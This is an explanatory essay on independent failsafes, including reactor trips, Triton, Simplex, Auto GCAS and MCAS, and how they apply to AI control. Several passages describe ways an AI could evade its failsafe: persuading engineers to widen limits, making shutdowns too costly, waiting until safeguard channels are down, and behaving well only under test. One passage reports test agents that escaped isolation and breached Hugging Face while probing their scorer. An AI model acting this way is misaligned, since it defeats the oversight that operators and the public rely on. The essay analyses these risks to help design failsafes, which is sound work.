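# Independent failsafes that can stop or correct an AI without directing it

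## What an independent failsafe is

An independent failsafe is a mechanism, separate from the system it acts on, that can stop, block or correct that system but has no authority to set its aims. Engineers have long built such mechanisms. For example, the brakes on a lift grip the rails when the cable snaps, whatever the lift's controller is doing. People who work on AI safety have applied the idea to AI systems, including hypothetical ones far more capable than their overseers.

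Suppose an AI runs a power grid. Every few seconds it takes in thousands of measurements and sends out orders to raise a power station's output, open a line or charge batteries. A small box with its own voltage and frequency meters sits on the cable that carries these orders. When the readings leave a fixed range, the box cuts the cable, and no further orders reach the equipment. The box can do nothing else, so it cannot start a power station and has no part in deciding whether the grid should favour cheap or clean power. The AI is the *primary system*, meaning the system that chooses and carries out actions, and the box is the *failsafe* that monitors it.

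### Stopping, correcting and directing

Cutting the cable is a *halt*, which ends or pauses the primary system's operation. A more elaborate box could have the power of *veto*, which blocks one proposed action or plan while the primary system keeps running. For example, it might block an order to open the line that feeds a hospital and let the other orders through. A failsafe with the greater power of *correction* can replace an action with a safer one that engineers prepared beforehand, or restore an earlier state, such as yesterday's settings. *Direction* is the power to choose what the primary system aims at or does next, and a failsafe should not have it. The grid company directs the AI when it sets low prices as the goal or orders a particular gas plant to start at six.

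*The Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025), a set of research priorities from a conference in Singapore, describes off-switches that shut an AI system down, hardware that blocks or halts computing jobs when they fail an authentication check, and override protocols that replace harmful outputs with safe ones. It describes overrides as offering "a final failsafe against harmful behaviour".

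The distinction between correcting an AI and directing it is less clear than the definitions suggest. Someone chose the prepared action that a correction puts in place, and if corrections are frequent enough, that person is more or less running the grid. Repeated vetoes can also direct the AI, since rejecting every plan except one in effect selects that plan. A halt leaves the least room for direction.

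### Why designers want the split

The case for the split is that the harm from an error seems to be limited when the error is in a device that can only stop things, but not when it is in the choice of goals. If the grid company gives the AI a bad goal, such as cutting costs with no penalty for blackouts in districts that use little power, a more skilful AI does more harm to the people in those districts. If the engineers give the box a bad threshold, it may cut the cable when it should not, or fail to cut it when it should.

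Simplicity also helps. If a device only compares two readings with fixed limits, engineers can test it across its whole range, which nobody can do for the AI. This is part of why public guidance advises against giving the newest AI this job. CISA and ASD's ACSC's *Principles for the secure integration of artificial intelligence in operational technology*, by the American and Australian cybersecurity agencies with partners in other countries, covers AI in the computer systems that run physical equipment. It advises that large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, "almost certainly should not" make safety decisions there, because they can be unreliable and can produce plausible but false readings.

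One objection to such a simple failsafe comes from cybernetics, the study of control in machines and organisms. Under Ashby's law of requisite variety, as Song and colleagues state it, a control system must generally be at least as complex as the system it controls before anyone can guarantee safety. A box with two meters and one switch is far simpler than the AI. It can still be enough if the AI has a *safe state*, a condition in which people can leave the system without harm following. The law applies when different kinds of trouble call for different responses. If one response leads to an acceptable state whatever the AI was doing, the box needs only that response.

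The failsafe still has to detect the trouble, and its two meters detect only what affects voltage or frequency. An AI that leaked customers' data would pass every check. So the argument for a simple failsafe holds only if a safe state exists and the harm affects something simple enough to measure.

### What independence requires

A failsafe is *independent* if nothing the primary system does, and no fault in it, disables or misleads the failsafe. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) uses a similar definition, under which equipment is independent if it can perform its function regardless of how other equipment operates or fails, and regardless of the effects of the event it exists to handle. The second condition is easy to forget. A failsafe for a power grid needs a battery, for example, because it would lose power in a blackout if it ran on electricity from that grid.

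For the grid box, independence comes down to four things:

- **Separate sensing.** If the box reads the voltage from the AI's own data feed, a false figure in the feed fools both. The box needs its own meters. CISA and ASD's ACSC recommend something similar for staff, who should learn to check AI outputs against other sensors, voltage readings and even their own senses.
- **Separate judgement.** The rule for cutting must not come from the AI. A second copy of the same model, reading good meters, would tend to repeat the first copy's mistakes, which is a case of *common-cause failure*: one fault or mistaken assumption that defeats two supposedly separate safeguards together.
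- **A separate route to the actuators**, the switches and valves that act on the physical world. A box that has to ask the AI's control software to stop has no power once that software misbehaves.
- **No write access by the primary system.** The AI must not be able to change the box's limits, its program or its logs.

Independence is partly physical. A standard for electrical and control equipment in nuclear plants, as GlobalSpec summarises its scope, calls for physical separation and electrical isolation, so that a fault in one system does not spread to the next. These measures are not enough for an AI, because the nuclear definitions deal with equipment that breaks, while an AI may look for weaknesses in its failsafe. An AI can also reach the failsafe through people, for instance by reporting that the meters need recalibrating. An engineer who believes the report and widens the limits has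 in practice given the AI write access to the failsafe, even though no data line connects the two.

### Missed stops, false stops and the cost of halting

A failsafe makes a *missed stop* if it does not act when it should, and a *false stop* if it acts when it should not. Designers trade these against each other. Narrower limits on the box catch more dangerous orders, but they also make it cut the cable more often when nothing is wrong. Designers face the same choice in deciding what the box does when it breaks. Train brakes stay off only while air pressure holds them off, so a leak stops the train. A grid box that worked the same way would cut the cable whenever its battery died, which would be a false stop. The opposite design would leave the cable connected but unprotected.

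The trade is worse than it looks when dangers are rare, because most stops can then be false even if the box seldom errs. Suppose the box checks the grid once a minute, about 525,600 times a year, and cuts wrongly in one check out of 100,000. It will produce about five false stops a year. If the AI sends a dangerous order once in ten years, operators will see around fifty false stops for every real one, and someone will eventually propose disconnecting the box. CISA and ASD's ACSC ask operators to compare false positives with the base rate of true ones, and warn that false alarms cause needless downtime and wear down staff attention.

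How much harm a false stop does depends on the safe state, and a grid has no obvious one. After the AI is cut off, the equipment holds the last order it received while demand keeps changing. Supply and demand soon stop matching, so ordinary controllers without AI or human operators have to take over. Song and colleagues give this need for a replacement as one reason why shutting down an AI is hard, using the example of driving, which a specialised system must take over. Their other reason is that many AI systems run in several places at once. CISA and ASD's ACSC advise operators to set thresholds for falling back to non-AI systems and to plan how to bypass or replace the AI without disrupting critical operations. The fallback can deteriorate even while the failsafe still works because, as the agencies also point out, staff who rely on the AI may lose the skills to run the equipment by hand.

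Automatic stopping devices did damage in Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025, though AI plays no part in the investigators' account. Generators have protection that disconnects them when the voltage gets too high. According to the *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026) from ENTSO-E, the association of Europe's grid operators, 355 megawatts of generation disconnected in Granada at 12:32:57, 727 megawatts in Badajoz nineteen seconds later, and another 928 megawatts across five provinces one second after that.

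These generators had been holding the voltage down by absorbing reactive power, the part of an alternating current that flows back and forth without doing work. Each disconnection removed some of that absorption, so the voltage rose for the remaining generators and pushed more of them over their limits. By 12:33:21, twenty-four seconds after the first trip, Spain had lost its alternating-current lines to France and Morocco, and Spain and Portugal were losing power.

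Other safeguards did not help. Load shedding automatically disconnected customers to bring demand back into line with supply, but ENTSO-E found that it could not stop a collapse caused by overvoltage. Disconnecting customers reduces the load on the lines, and lightly loaded lines tend to raise the voltage. The grid also had shunt reactors, coils that absorb reactive power, but staff switched them by hand. About 58% of their capacity was connected at 12:32, and there was no time to add the rest.

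Some of the disconnections may have been false stops. Red Eléctrica (2025), Spain's grid operator, recommended a review of overvoltage settings in the networks that link generators to the grid, "to prevent future incorrect disconnections". Red Eléctrica is an interested party because its own grid failed. But the panel, whose leaders came from operators in Austria and Hungary, also found many protection settings that broke the applicable requirements or did not suit the needs of the system. It also found that Spain's upper voltage limit, which was 435 kilovolts compared with 420 in Portugal, was close to the level at which generators disconnect.

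Some of the trips may well have been right for the generator even though they harmed the grid. An owner has good reason to disconnect a transformer to save it from overvoltage, but disconnecting it raises the voltage for the neighbours. So "false stop" has a clear meaning only once someone has specified whose harm counts. According to ENTSO-E's *28 April 2025 Blackout* (2026), the trips were one cause among several, alongside oscillations and gaps in voltage control. The blackout was the first in the continental European grid in which a cascade of generator disconnections and rising voltage played a part.

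Halting an AI is itself an action with consequences. If the box had been on the AI's cable that afternoon, its two meters would have shown that the voltage was out of range, but not whether the AI's orders had caused the surge or the AI was correcting it. Cutting the cable would have been right in the first case. In the second, with the AI halfway through connecting the remaining reactors, it would have stopped the remedy.

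### Limiting what an AI can do and shaping what it wants

A failsafe limits what an AI can do. The other broad approach is to shape what the AI wants, so that it doesn't want to send dangerous orders. The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls these capability control and motivation selection. Song and colleagues similarly distinguish *control*, which means monitoring a system after its creation and intervening where needed, from *alignment*, which means building or modifying an AI so that its behaviour, goals and values are the intended ones.

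A failsafe is appealing because it should work even if alignment has failed. The box cuts the cable whether the AI's goals are good or bad, but only as long as the AI leaves the box alone. An AI that couldn't achieve its goal after a cut has a reason to prevent one. It might do so without touching the box, by running the grid with so little spare capacity that any cut would cause a blackout. The company itself would then want the cable left connected.

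In this way, a failsafe that belongs to capability control often needs some motivation selection too. Song and colleagues treat off-switches as a conventional engineering problem. They discuss systems that act to prevent their own shutdown under a different heading, where they bring in *corrigibility*, research on ensuring that a powerful AI agent will let an authorised person change its goals or shut it down. Corrigibility concerns what the AI is disposed to do, so more wiring in the box can't provide it.

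If a failsafe that reads only two meters is too crude to judge the primary system's plans, designers may want to put an AI in the failsafe, and then they have to get that AI's motives right as well. Separate wiring may be nearly enough for a narrow controller that can't model its own off-switch, but it becomes less adequate as the primary system gets better at planning and persuading.

### Four questions for any failsafe

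Failsafes differ a great deal in what they are made of. Some are metal rods, some are programs, and some are legal orders. The same four questions apply to each:

1. **What may it do?** It may have the power to halt, veto or correct, and the answer includes how close that power comes to direction.
2. **What does it depend on?** The grid box needs its meters, its battery, well-chosen limits and something to take over after the cut.
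3. **Can the primary system affect it?** Damage and false data are the obvious routes. Persuading the people in charge is another, and so is making a stop too expensive to use.
4. **Can it become a danger itself?** A false stop can do harm directly, as the generators' protection did in Spain, and whoever controls a failsafe can use the threat of a stop to gain a say over the primary system's aims.

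## Reactor trips and chemical plant shutdown systems

Operators of nuclear and chemical plants have relied on independent failsafes for decades. The plant's primary system is its process control system, the instruments and computers that keep it at a chosen output. This system makes continual small adjustments, such as opening a fuel valve slightly when a furnace cools. The failsafe is a separate protection system that stays idle until a measurement crosses a limit, then shuts the plant down. Reactor engineers call this shutdown a *trip* or a *scram*.

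### How a trip works

In a pressurised-water reactor, hot water from the core flows through steam generators, where it boils a second supply of water into steam for the turbine. If the water level in a steam generator falls too low, it can no longer remove enough heat from the core. Control rods, which absorb neutrons, can then stop the chain reaction. Electric power holds them up while the reactor runs.

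Idaho National Laboratory's *Westinghouse (W) Reactor Protection System (RPS)* divides the protection system of one common reactor design into instruments, logic, circuit breakers and rods. When the water level drops, they act in this order:

1. Several instruments measure the level separately. Each one switches when its own reading crosses a fixed limit, the *setpoint*.
2. Every switch counts as a vote in two separate sets of logic circuits. Each set issues a trip signal if enough instruments agree.
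3. The trip signal cuts the power to a small coil in a circuit breaker. The coil then releases a latch, and the breaker opens.
4. The current that holds up the rods runs through two such breakers in a row, so either one can cut it. The rods fall into the core under their own weight.

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Westinghouse Technology Systems Manual* describes the two sets of circuits as complete and independent. A chemical plant's shutdown system has the same basic design, with valves instead of rods. For example, compressed air might hold a furnace's fuel valve open against a spring. To trip the furnace, the system releases the air and the spring shuts the valve. The valve also shuts if the compressor fails. Los Alamos National Laboratory defines a "fail-safe" design as one that reaches a safe state and stays there when a component loses the energy that drives it.

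Like the grid box, the protection system needs its own sensors. If it shared a gauge with the controller and that gauge stuck at a high reading, the controller would cut the water supply and the protection system wouldn't trip, even as the vessel ran dry. American nuclear regulations, reprinted by CustomsMobile, include separate design criteria on separating protection from control, on the protection system's independence, and on how it fails.

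### Why it can trip the plant but not run it

The protection system can act on the rods only by cutting their power, which lowers them. It cannot lift them, so no combination of votes, right or wrong, can raise the reactor's output. Running the plant takes continuous decisions about rod positions, water flow and steam demand. The protection system has no target output and no connection through which it could adjust the plant to reach one.

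In an accident, a reactor's protection system shuts down the reactor and also starts emergency equipment, such as pumps that inject water. This is correction rather than direction, since engineers chose the actions beforehand. The plant's staff decide whether to restart the reactor.

### Voting and testing

If any one sensor could trip the plant, a single broken sensor would shut it down unnecessarily. If there were only two sensors and both had to signal danger, one dead sensor would block a necessary trip. Many designs therefore use three sensors and trip when any two signal danger. The table assumes that each sensor misses one real danger in 100, gives a false alarm in one quiet period in 100, and fails independently of the others.

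| Rule for tripping | Missed stops per 10,000 dangers | False stops per 10,000 quiet periods |
|---|---|---|
| The only sensor votes to trip | 100 | 100 |
| Either of two sensors | 1 | 199 |
| Both of two sensors | 199 | 1 |
| Any two of three sensors | 3 | 3 |

The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Nuclear Energy Activist Toolkit #11* describes another voting rule, in which four water-level sensors are split into two pairs and a trip requires at least one vote from each pair. Spare sensors also let staff test the system while the reactor runs.

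Staff have to test a protection system because it can sit idle for months, and a fault in an idle part has no visible effect. Suppose a breaker develops a sticking latch once in ten years on average. If staff test it once a year, the fault goes unnoticed for six months on average, and the breaker is useless about 5% of the time. Monthly tests reduce this to about 0.4%.

### Faults that channels share

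All of these figures depend on the failures being independent. Suppose a plant has two channels, either of which can trip it, and each fails once in 100 demands (occasions when the plant needs a trip). If the failures are independent, both channels fail together once in 10,000 demands, because 1/100 × 1/100 is 1/10,000.

Now suppose that a tenth of each channel's failures come from a cause that disables both, such as the wrong grease. That cause alone disables both channels ten times in 10,000 demands. Each channel's other failures, nine in 1,000 demands, coincide by chance about 0.8 times in 10,000. Both channels therefore fail together about 11 times in 10,000 demands, roughly eleven times as often as independent channels would.

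A third identical channel would hardly help, because the shared cause would remain and the total risk would fall only from 10.8 to about 10 in 10,000. If failures were fully independent, the third channel would reduce the risk to one in a million. Halving the share of common failures would reduce the original pair's risk to about six in 10,000. Designers who want a more reliable failsafe are therefore often better off with *diversity*, meaning channels that work on different principles, than with more identical channels.

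### Salem, February 1983

On 22 February 1983, Unit 1 of the Salem nuclear plant in New Jersey was starting up and had reached 20% power when part of its electrical supply failed. Staff lost control of the water supply to the steam generators, and the water level in them fell. The protection system sent a trip signal, but both breakers stayed closed.

A supervisor had ordered a manual trip at about the same moment, and it worked. It came 3.6 seconds after the automatic signal, according to a letter from the NRC (1983) to Senator Joseph Biden. Nobody noticed that the automatic trip had failed. The operators were dealing with many other alarms and a problem with the manual trip switch. Staff later read the computer's printout of the event but checked only the order of the entries, not the time between them. The automatic signal came first, so they concluded that it had tripped the reactor,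 and they restarted the plant the next day.

On 25 February, at 12% power, the water level fell again and both breakers failed again. Operators tripped the reactor by hand 25 seconds later, according to the NRC's *LER No. 272/83-011 and -012*, a later risk analysis of both events. An early NRC notice gave the delay as about 30 seconds. The first failure was discovered only after this second one, through a closer look at the computer records.

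Both breakers at Salem had the same fault. The coil lost power as designed, but the latch it should have released was stuck, so the fail-safe principle gave no protection. The operators' manual switch also sent current to a different coil, which opened the breaker by another mechanism. Only the manual switch could use this diverse mechanism, so engineers afterwards connected the automatic signal to that coil as well.

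Earlier warnings included a breaker failure in a test at the station in August 1982 and another during a trip in January 1983, both covered in the NRC's *LER No. 311/83-001 and 311/82-072*. In its letter to Biden, the NRC blamed inadequate maintenance and management. The plant's list of safety equipment did not correctly include the breakers, and maintenance on them had been classified as unrelated to safety. Commissioner John Ahearne wanted the letter to add that a manufacturer's representative who had guided work on the breakers in January didn't know about the relevant technical bulletins either.

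An earlier government study had estimated the chance of a failed trip at 3.6 in 100,000 demands. At that rate, the odds of two independent failures like those at Salem would have been about one in 770 million. But the same fault caused both Salem failures, and nobody had repaired it in between. The NRC also told Biden that it knew of precursors to failed trips at a rate of about one in 10,000 demands, and that the true risk might be higher than the figure it had been using.

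Neither event damaged the reactor, partly because it was at low power. The later analysis still put the chance of core damage at about 2 in 1,000 for each event, allowing for the possibility that operators would not step in. For a reactor at full power that lost all its feedwater, the NRC estimated that a manual trip within about 90 seconds would keep the pressure below the level at which emergency cooling valves might deform. Salem's 25 seconds would have been fast enough, but if the control room switches had failed too, someone would have had to go to a room two floors below, which takes about a minute.

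The remedies addressed the equipment more directly than the cause of the failure. In an NRC record of a meeting, W. Kerr asked how a second, diverse trip system addressed a failure caused by poor maintenance and management. The question was fair, because a careless crew can neglect both kinds of breaker. Diversity still helps, because two different mechanisms are less likely to seize up at around the same time. The plant's owner also proposed a new schedule for testing the breakers. Houston (1983), in *Proposed Scram Breaker Test Frequencies at Salem Unit 1*, passed the proposal on to the NRC staff preparing the case for a restart.

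### Triton, 2017

The breakers at Salem stuck by accident, but in 2017 attackers deliberately targeted the failsafe of a petrochemical plant in the Middle East. Hart Energy reports that others had identified the plant as the Petro Rabigh complex in Saudi Arabia. According to the FBI's *TRITON Malware Remains Threat to Global Critical Infrastructure Industrial Control Systems (ICS)* (2022), malicious software called Triton gave the attackers complete remote control of the plant's safety controllers, the computers that start an emergency shutdown.

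The Department of Justice's *Four Russian Government Employees Charged in Two Historical Hacking Campaigns* summarises an indictment of a programmer at a Russian defence ministry institute. The indictment alleges that he and others designed the Triton malware to make the plant run unsafely while everything appeared normal, but that it instead caused a fault and the safety system shut the plant down twice. No court has tested these allegations, but the FBI also attributes the shutdown to bugs in the malware, which some of the controllers detected as an anomaly.

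If the attackers had written better code, the plant would probably have kept running with a failsafe that the attackers controlled. Its staff might have found out only when they needed a trip and none came, because a controller gives few outward signs of whether it still works when nothing requires it to act.

The attackers could not have caused a disaster through the failsafe alone. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security (2017) quotes an American agency's analysis that safety systems "do not directly control the process", so a degraded one will not make a working process malfunction. Harm would require a fault in the process or a second attack on its controls at the same time. Allowing a failsafe to trip the plant but not run it therefore also limits what an intruder can do with it. An intruder could still force false stops, which are costly and sometimes dangerous.

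The Triton attackers reached the safety system through the plant's other networks, so it was less independent than its separate hardware suggested. The FBI advises plants to keep safety systems on isolated networks and to let data flow only outwards from them. It warns that attackers could design similar malware for other manufacturers' safety systems.

After the August attack, the same group broke into a file server at the plant to find out how the staff had responded. Unlike a mechanical fault such as a stuck latch, an attacker can study how people respond.

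### Stopping in the right order

The control rods at Salem could be dropped at any time, and dropping them was the right first step. Shutting down a chemical plant often takes more care. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026), a legal study of how societies stop machines and AI systems, treats the process plant as the model of sequenced shutdown and contrasts it with an escalator, where one red button is usually enough.

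When two chemicals react in a tank and give off heat, a failsafe that abruptly cuts all power to the tank can cause the release it is meant to prevent. The power cut stops the stirrer and the cooling pump along with the feed. The chemicals already inside keep reacting, and without cooling the temperature and pressure can rise until a relief valve opens or the tank bursts.

A safer shutdown stops the feed first and keeps the stirring and cooling going until the reaction dies down. In a fire or leak, some valves divide the plant into sections and others release the gas to a flare, a tall burner. Operators may have to empty the sections in turn, because the flare might not be able to burn the gas from all of them at once.

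In a chemical plant, the rule that every part should go to its safe position when it loses power takes more thought to apply, because the safe position differs between parts. A feed valve should close, but a valve that vents gas to the flare should usually open. A cooling pump has no safe position without power, so it needs a backup supply. Nuclear reactors have a similar problem, because the core keeps producing heat after the control rods drop and still needs cooling water.

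A sequence is also harder to keep simple. The failsafe must complete several steps, its equipment must keep working for minutes or hours, and it may need to track the progress of each step. The engineers who write the sequence in effect decide how the plant runs during the shutdown. This is still correction rather than direction, provided every sequence ends with the plant at rest.

### From faulty parts to an AI that adapts

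Reactor designers don't rely on the trip alone. If it fails, emergency cooling and a strong building around the reactor stand between the core and the public. Turchin (2021), in *Catching Treacherous Turn*, adapts this layered defence to AI. He proposes four layers:

- a fail-safe design for the AI itself
- limits on what the AI can do, with circuit breakers that stop it when it starts to improve itself or turn against its owners
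- isolation from the outside world
- measures to stop an AI that has already escaped

He argues that more than 50 mutually independent measures could give a fairly high chance of containing an AI of about human ability. He doubts they would contain a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people, and wants to use them to prevent anyone from creating one.

The circuit breakers depend on early detection. A reactor's neutron detectors can pick up a runaway chain reaction as it begins, because the reaction gives off neutrons whether or not anyone is measuring them. Turchin suggests that an AI's decision to deceive its owners might be detectable in the same way, because the AI can't start hiding its thoughts until it has decided to. But he concedes that the window for detecting this decision might last only a millisecond, and that outsiders can't read the internal processes of most neural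 networks.

Turchin also recommends using a powerful AI as rarely as possible. He calculates that if each use has a one in 10,000 chance of causing a disastrous error, there is about a 90% chance of getting through 1,000 uses without one. Engineers do the same kind of calculation for breakers. It works if errors occur at random, but an AI that wanted to get past its safeguards could choose when to try.

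If each of the two independent channels from earlier is out of action 1% of the time, both are out together 0.01% of the time, or about 53 minutes a year. An emergency that comes at random has a one in 10,000 chance of falling in those minutes. That figure wouldn't describe the risk from an AI that could tell when both channels were down, because the AI could wait until then to act, even though the channels would be as reliable as before. With the shared faults included, it would have more than nine hours a year in which to act.

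There is some evidence that AI systems can work around their safeguards. Perez describes a July 2026 OpenAI test of its models' hacking skills, in which about 1,200 AI agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another found a way to communicate. They reached the open internet, and about 700 of them broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Investigators concluded that the agents were mainly trying to work out how the program that scored them worked, so the episode is only weak evidence that AI systems resist being shut down. It is stronger evidence against treating layers of safeguards as independent, because the same agents got through several barriers in turn. Hugging Face, which was not part of the test, detected and stopped the intrusion without knowing where it came from.

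Much of the plant engineer's practice still applies to AI. Separate sensors, one-way data links and a failsafe that can only stop things all leave an adaptive system with less to exploit. Diversity among the layers also matters, though AI models used as separate layers may share errors. Testing has to change more. Staff can learn from monthly tests how often a latch sticks, because the latch behaves the same way whether or not anyone is testing it, but an AI might recognise the test and behave well until it is over. Engineers therefore can't rely on a count of past successes, and need testers who look for ways around the failsafe, as an attacker would.

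## Flight systems that take over from the pilot or autopilot

An aircraft in flight cannot be shut down safely the way a reactor can by lowering its control rods. If a failsafe only disconnected the autopilot during a dive, the dive would continue. The failsafe therefore has to correct the aircraft's path by steering it briefly. Its designers have to decide when it takes over, how much control it gets and when it must hand back control.

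### The Simplex architecture

The computer scientist Lui Sha described a general answer in a 2001 paper, "Using Simplicity to Control Complexity". His design, the *Simplex architecture*, has three parts:

- a complex controller that performs well but that nobody can prove safe
- a simple controller that performs less well but that engineers have verified
- a monitor that switches from the complex controller to the simple one when there is danger

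The complex controller is the primary system, and the other two parts make up the failsafe. Crenshaw (2008), whose doctoral committee Sha chaired, describes Simplex as a way to combine two algorithms to get the safety of one and the features of the other. Engineers first used Simplex to test new controllers on safety-critical systems and to update running control software, according to *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025).

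Sha explains the idea with a sorting example in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*. Suppose there are two sorting programs, a fast one that nobody has managed to verify and a slow one that has been verified. A small checker lets the fast program rearrange the items in a list but not add, delete or change any, then checks in one pass whether the result is in order. If the fast program gets it wrong or takes too long, the slow one sorts the list. The final list is always correct, even if a person sorting by hand replaces the fast program.

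Steering is harder to check than sorting, because there may be no way to tell whether a command is the right one. In Sha's solution, the monitor checks only whether the aircraft would still be stable enough after the command for the simple controller to take over. It rejects any command that might lead to instability and lets the others through.

The *recoverable region* is the set of all conditions from which the simple controller can still bring the aircraft to safety. The complex controller can operate freely inside the region, but the monitor has to step in before the aircraft leaves it. Sha's example is the Boeing 777. Its normal control software was new and complex, while its backup used control laws from the 747, which had been in service for over 25 years. Under the normal software, the 777 is supposed to stay within conditions that the backup can handle.

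### Working out when to switch

A vehicle driving straight at a wall shows how engineers compute the switching point. An untrusted computer controls the vehicle's speed, and the simple controller can only brake, which slows the vehicle by 5 metres per second every second. The vehicle's stopping distance is *v*²/(2*b*), where *v* is its speed and *b* is the braking rate. At 20 metres per second (72 km/h), that is 400/10, or 40 metres. The vehicle is in the recoverable region whenever the wall is at least the stopping distance away.

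Waiting until exactly 40 metres would be too late, because the monitor doesn't check continuously. Suppose it checks every half second and the computer can accelerate by at most 2 metres per second every second. The monitor has to allow for the worst thing the computer could do before the next check, which is to accelerate the whole time:

1. In half a second the vehicle covers 10.25 metres.
2. Its speed rises to 21 metres per second.
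3. Braking from that speed takes 21²/10, or 44.1 metres.
4. The monitor therefore needs 10.25 + 44.1 = 54.35 metres to leave the computer in charge until the next check.

If *T* is the time between checks and *a* is the greatest acceleration, the switching distance is *vT* + ½*aT*² + (*v* + *aT*)²/2*b*. It grows quickly with speed:

| Speed (metres per second) | Distance needed to stop (metres) | Distance at which the monitor takes over (metres) |
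|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 17.35 |
| 20 | 40 | 54.35 |
| 30 | 90 | 111.35 |

If the wall is closer than the switching distance, the monitor applies the brakes. The vehicle has room to stop because the previous check allowed for anything the computer could do before the next one. So a vehicle that passes the first check can never hit the wall, as long as the numbers are right.

This is a stronger kind of protection than a low failure rate, because the wall calculation already covers the worst action the computer could take at every moment. A hostile computer is therefore no more able to hit the wall than a faulty one. By contrast, an AI that could tell when a reactor's breakers were stuck could wait until then to act. The computer could still do harm that the wall calculation doesn't cover, such as by parking across the exit of a fire station.

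The complex software could also attack the failsafe. Sha therefore asks engineers to verify that faults in that software cannot corrupt the simple controller, that the simple controller always runs on time, and that it works despite every fault the designers have allowed for. One of his group's projects was to build the trusted part directly into a programmable chip, where faults in the operating system couldn't affect it.

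The guarantee also fails if the numbers are wrong. On a wet road, the brakes might slow the vehicle by only 4 metres per second every second. In the worst case, it would hit the wall at about 34 km/h even though the monitor had worked as designed. The designers could assume a wet road from the start and have the monitor switch at about 65 metres, but on dry roads it would then intervene 11 metres earlier than necessary.

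### Ground collision avoidance on the F-16

Fighter pilots can lose consciousness in a hard turn, lose their sense of which way is up, or concentrate on a target for too long. Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* cites US Air Force figures that 75% of F-16 pilot deaths come from flying a working aircraft into the ground. The company developed the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) with the Air Force and NASA to prevent these crashes. In Simplex terms, the pilot is the complex controller.

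The F-16's collision-avoidance system combines the aircraft's position and velocity with a digital map of the terrain (Doby, 2014, *F-16 collision-avoidance system could save lives*). It continuously predicts the aircraft's path and, according to Air Force Reserve Command, takes over the instant that path touches the terrain. It then rolls the aircraft upright and pulls up at about five times the force of gravity until the aircraft is certain to clear the ground. Control then returns to the pilot, who can also override the system.

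In a five-g pull-up, gravity cancels about one fifth of the pull, leaving about four times the force of gravity to bend the aircraft's path upwards. By a rough calculation, an aircraft flying at 250 metres per second would lose about 210 metres of height pulling out of a 30-degree dive and about 800 metres pulling out of a 60-degree dive. If it first needed a second to roll upright, it would lose another 125 metres in the 30-degree dive. The system therefore has to predict the height needed for each dive, because a fixed minimum high enough for steep dives would be needlessly high for shallow ones.

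Acting as late as possible also keeps the system from interfering with pilots who are flying low on purpose. Older systems only gave warnings. According to Dayton Daily News' *New tech tool developed at Wright-Patt saving lives*, Air Force researchers reported that F-16 pilots had found these warnings a nuisance for 40 years and that the older systems had not improved the accident rate. A warning is also useless to a pilot who has passed out. Whitcomb, Processor and colleagues (2011) therefore argued in *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System design, integration, & flight test* that further large reductions in accidents would require a system that flies the aircraft out of danger itself.

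In development tests that ended in 2010, the system pulled up 1,670 times on 103 flights without a failure, according to Air Combat Command. If the tests were representative, the failure rate is below about one in 560 pull-ups, with 95% confidence. The Air Force began using the system in late 2014, and Lockheed Martin now credits it with saving 13 pilots and 12 F-16s. NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские F-16 оснастят американской системой предотвращения столкновения с землей* (2026) reports that the head of the company's Israeli branch gave the same figures in December 2026, when she announced that Israel would install the system. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* lists 12 pilots and 11 aircraft, but the page is undated and its count may be older.

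In one case, a student pilot from the Arizona Air National Guard's 152nd Fighter Squadron passed out during a training flight. The system began rolling the aircraft upright, and the student woke up and pulled harder. Some pilots in other cases might have recovered unaided, so the count is partly a judgement. It also leaves out false pull-ups and any crashes the system failed to prevent. The laboratory estimates that the system can prevent 98% of F-16 deaths from flying into terrain. Aviation Week's *U.S. Navy Set To Install Auto GCAS For F/A-18E/Fs, EA-18s* reports that the US Navy will begin fitting it to two types of jet.

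The system is only partly independent. It works when the pilot is unconscious, which is what matters most, but the laboratory describes it as a software update, and it depends on the aircraft's navigation data. An error in the position data could mislead both the system and a pilot flying through cloud by instruments. The system comes close to directing the aircraft for the few seconds it steers, but it can perform only one manoeuvre and does not determine where the aircraft goes next.

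### MCAS on the Boeing 737 MAX

The 737 MAX also had a narrow function that could correct the pilots. Its engines were larger and further forward than those of earlier 737s, and at steep angles they tended to push the nose up. Boeing added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) to counter this. A sensor measured the *angle of attack*, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. If this angle was too steep while the pilots were flying by hand with the flaps up, MCAS tilted the tailplane to push the nose down.

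On 29 October 2018, Lion Air Flight 610 took off from Jakarta with an angle-of-attack sensor that read about 21 degrees too high. MCAS relied on that sensor alone, so it pushed the nose down even though the real angle was safe. The pilots could stop it with switches on their control columns, but it could act again five seconds after they released them. MCAS pushed the nose down more than twenty times before the aircraft crashed into the sea, killing all 189 people on board.

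The sensor on Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 failed soon after take-off on 10 March 2019, and MCAS again pushed the nose down. The crew cut the power to the motor that moved the tailplane, as Boeing had advised after the first crash. By then the aircraft was flying too fast for them to turn the tailplane back by hand. They appear to have restored the power, and MCAS acted once more. All 157 people on board died, bringing the death toll from both crashes to 346.

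In their 2019 report, Indonesia's accident investigators criticised MCAS's use of a single sensor. They also found that Boeing had made wrong assumptions about how crews would respond and had left MCAS out of the pilots' manuals. The same year, the US National Transportation Safety Board found that Boeing's tests of pilots' reactions to MCAS hadn't included the other alarms that a bad sensor would set off. Boeing had treated the pilots as the failsafe for MCAS without checking whether they could correct it with those alarms going off.

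The effect of a false alarm helps explain why Auto GCAS saved pilots and MCAS killed them, even though both systems make only one simple movement. If Auto GCAS pulls up for no reason, the aircraft usually gains height, which gives the pilot more time. A false correction by MCAS soon after take-off pointed the aircraft at the ground.

MCAS could also repeat its correction with no limit on the total. Each activation could move the tailplane by up to 2.5 degrees, so two could move it by up to 5 degrees unless the pilots moved it back. MCAS was supposed to stop once the angle of attack was safe again, but the broken sensor kept reporting a steep angle whatever the aircraft did. A rule for handing back control doesn't help if it depends on the same faulty reading that started the correction.

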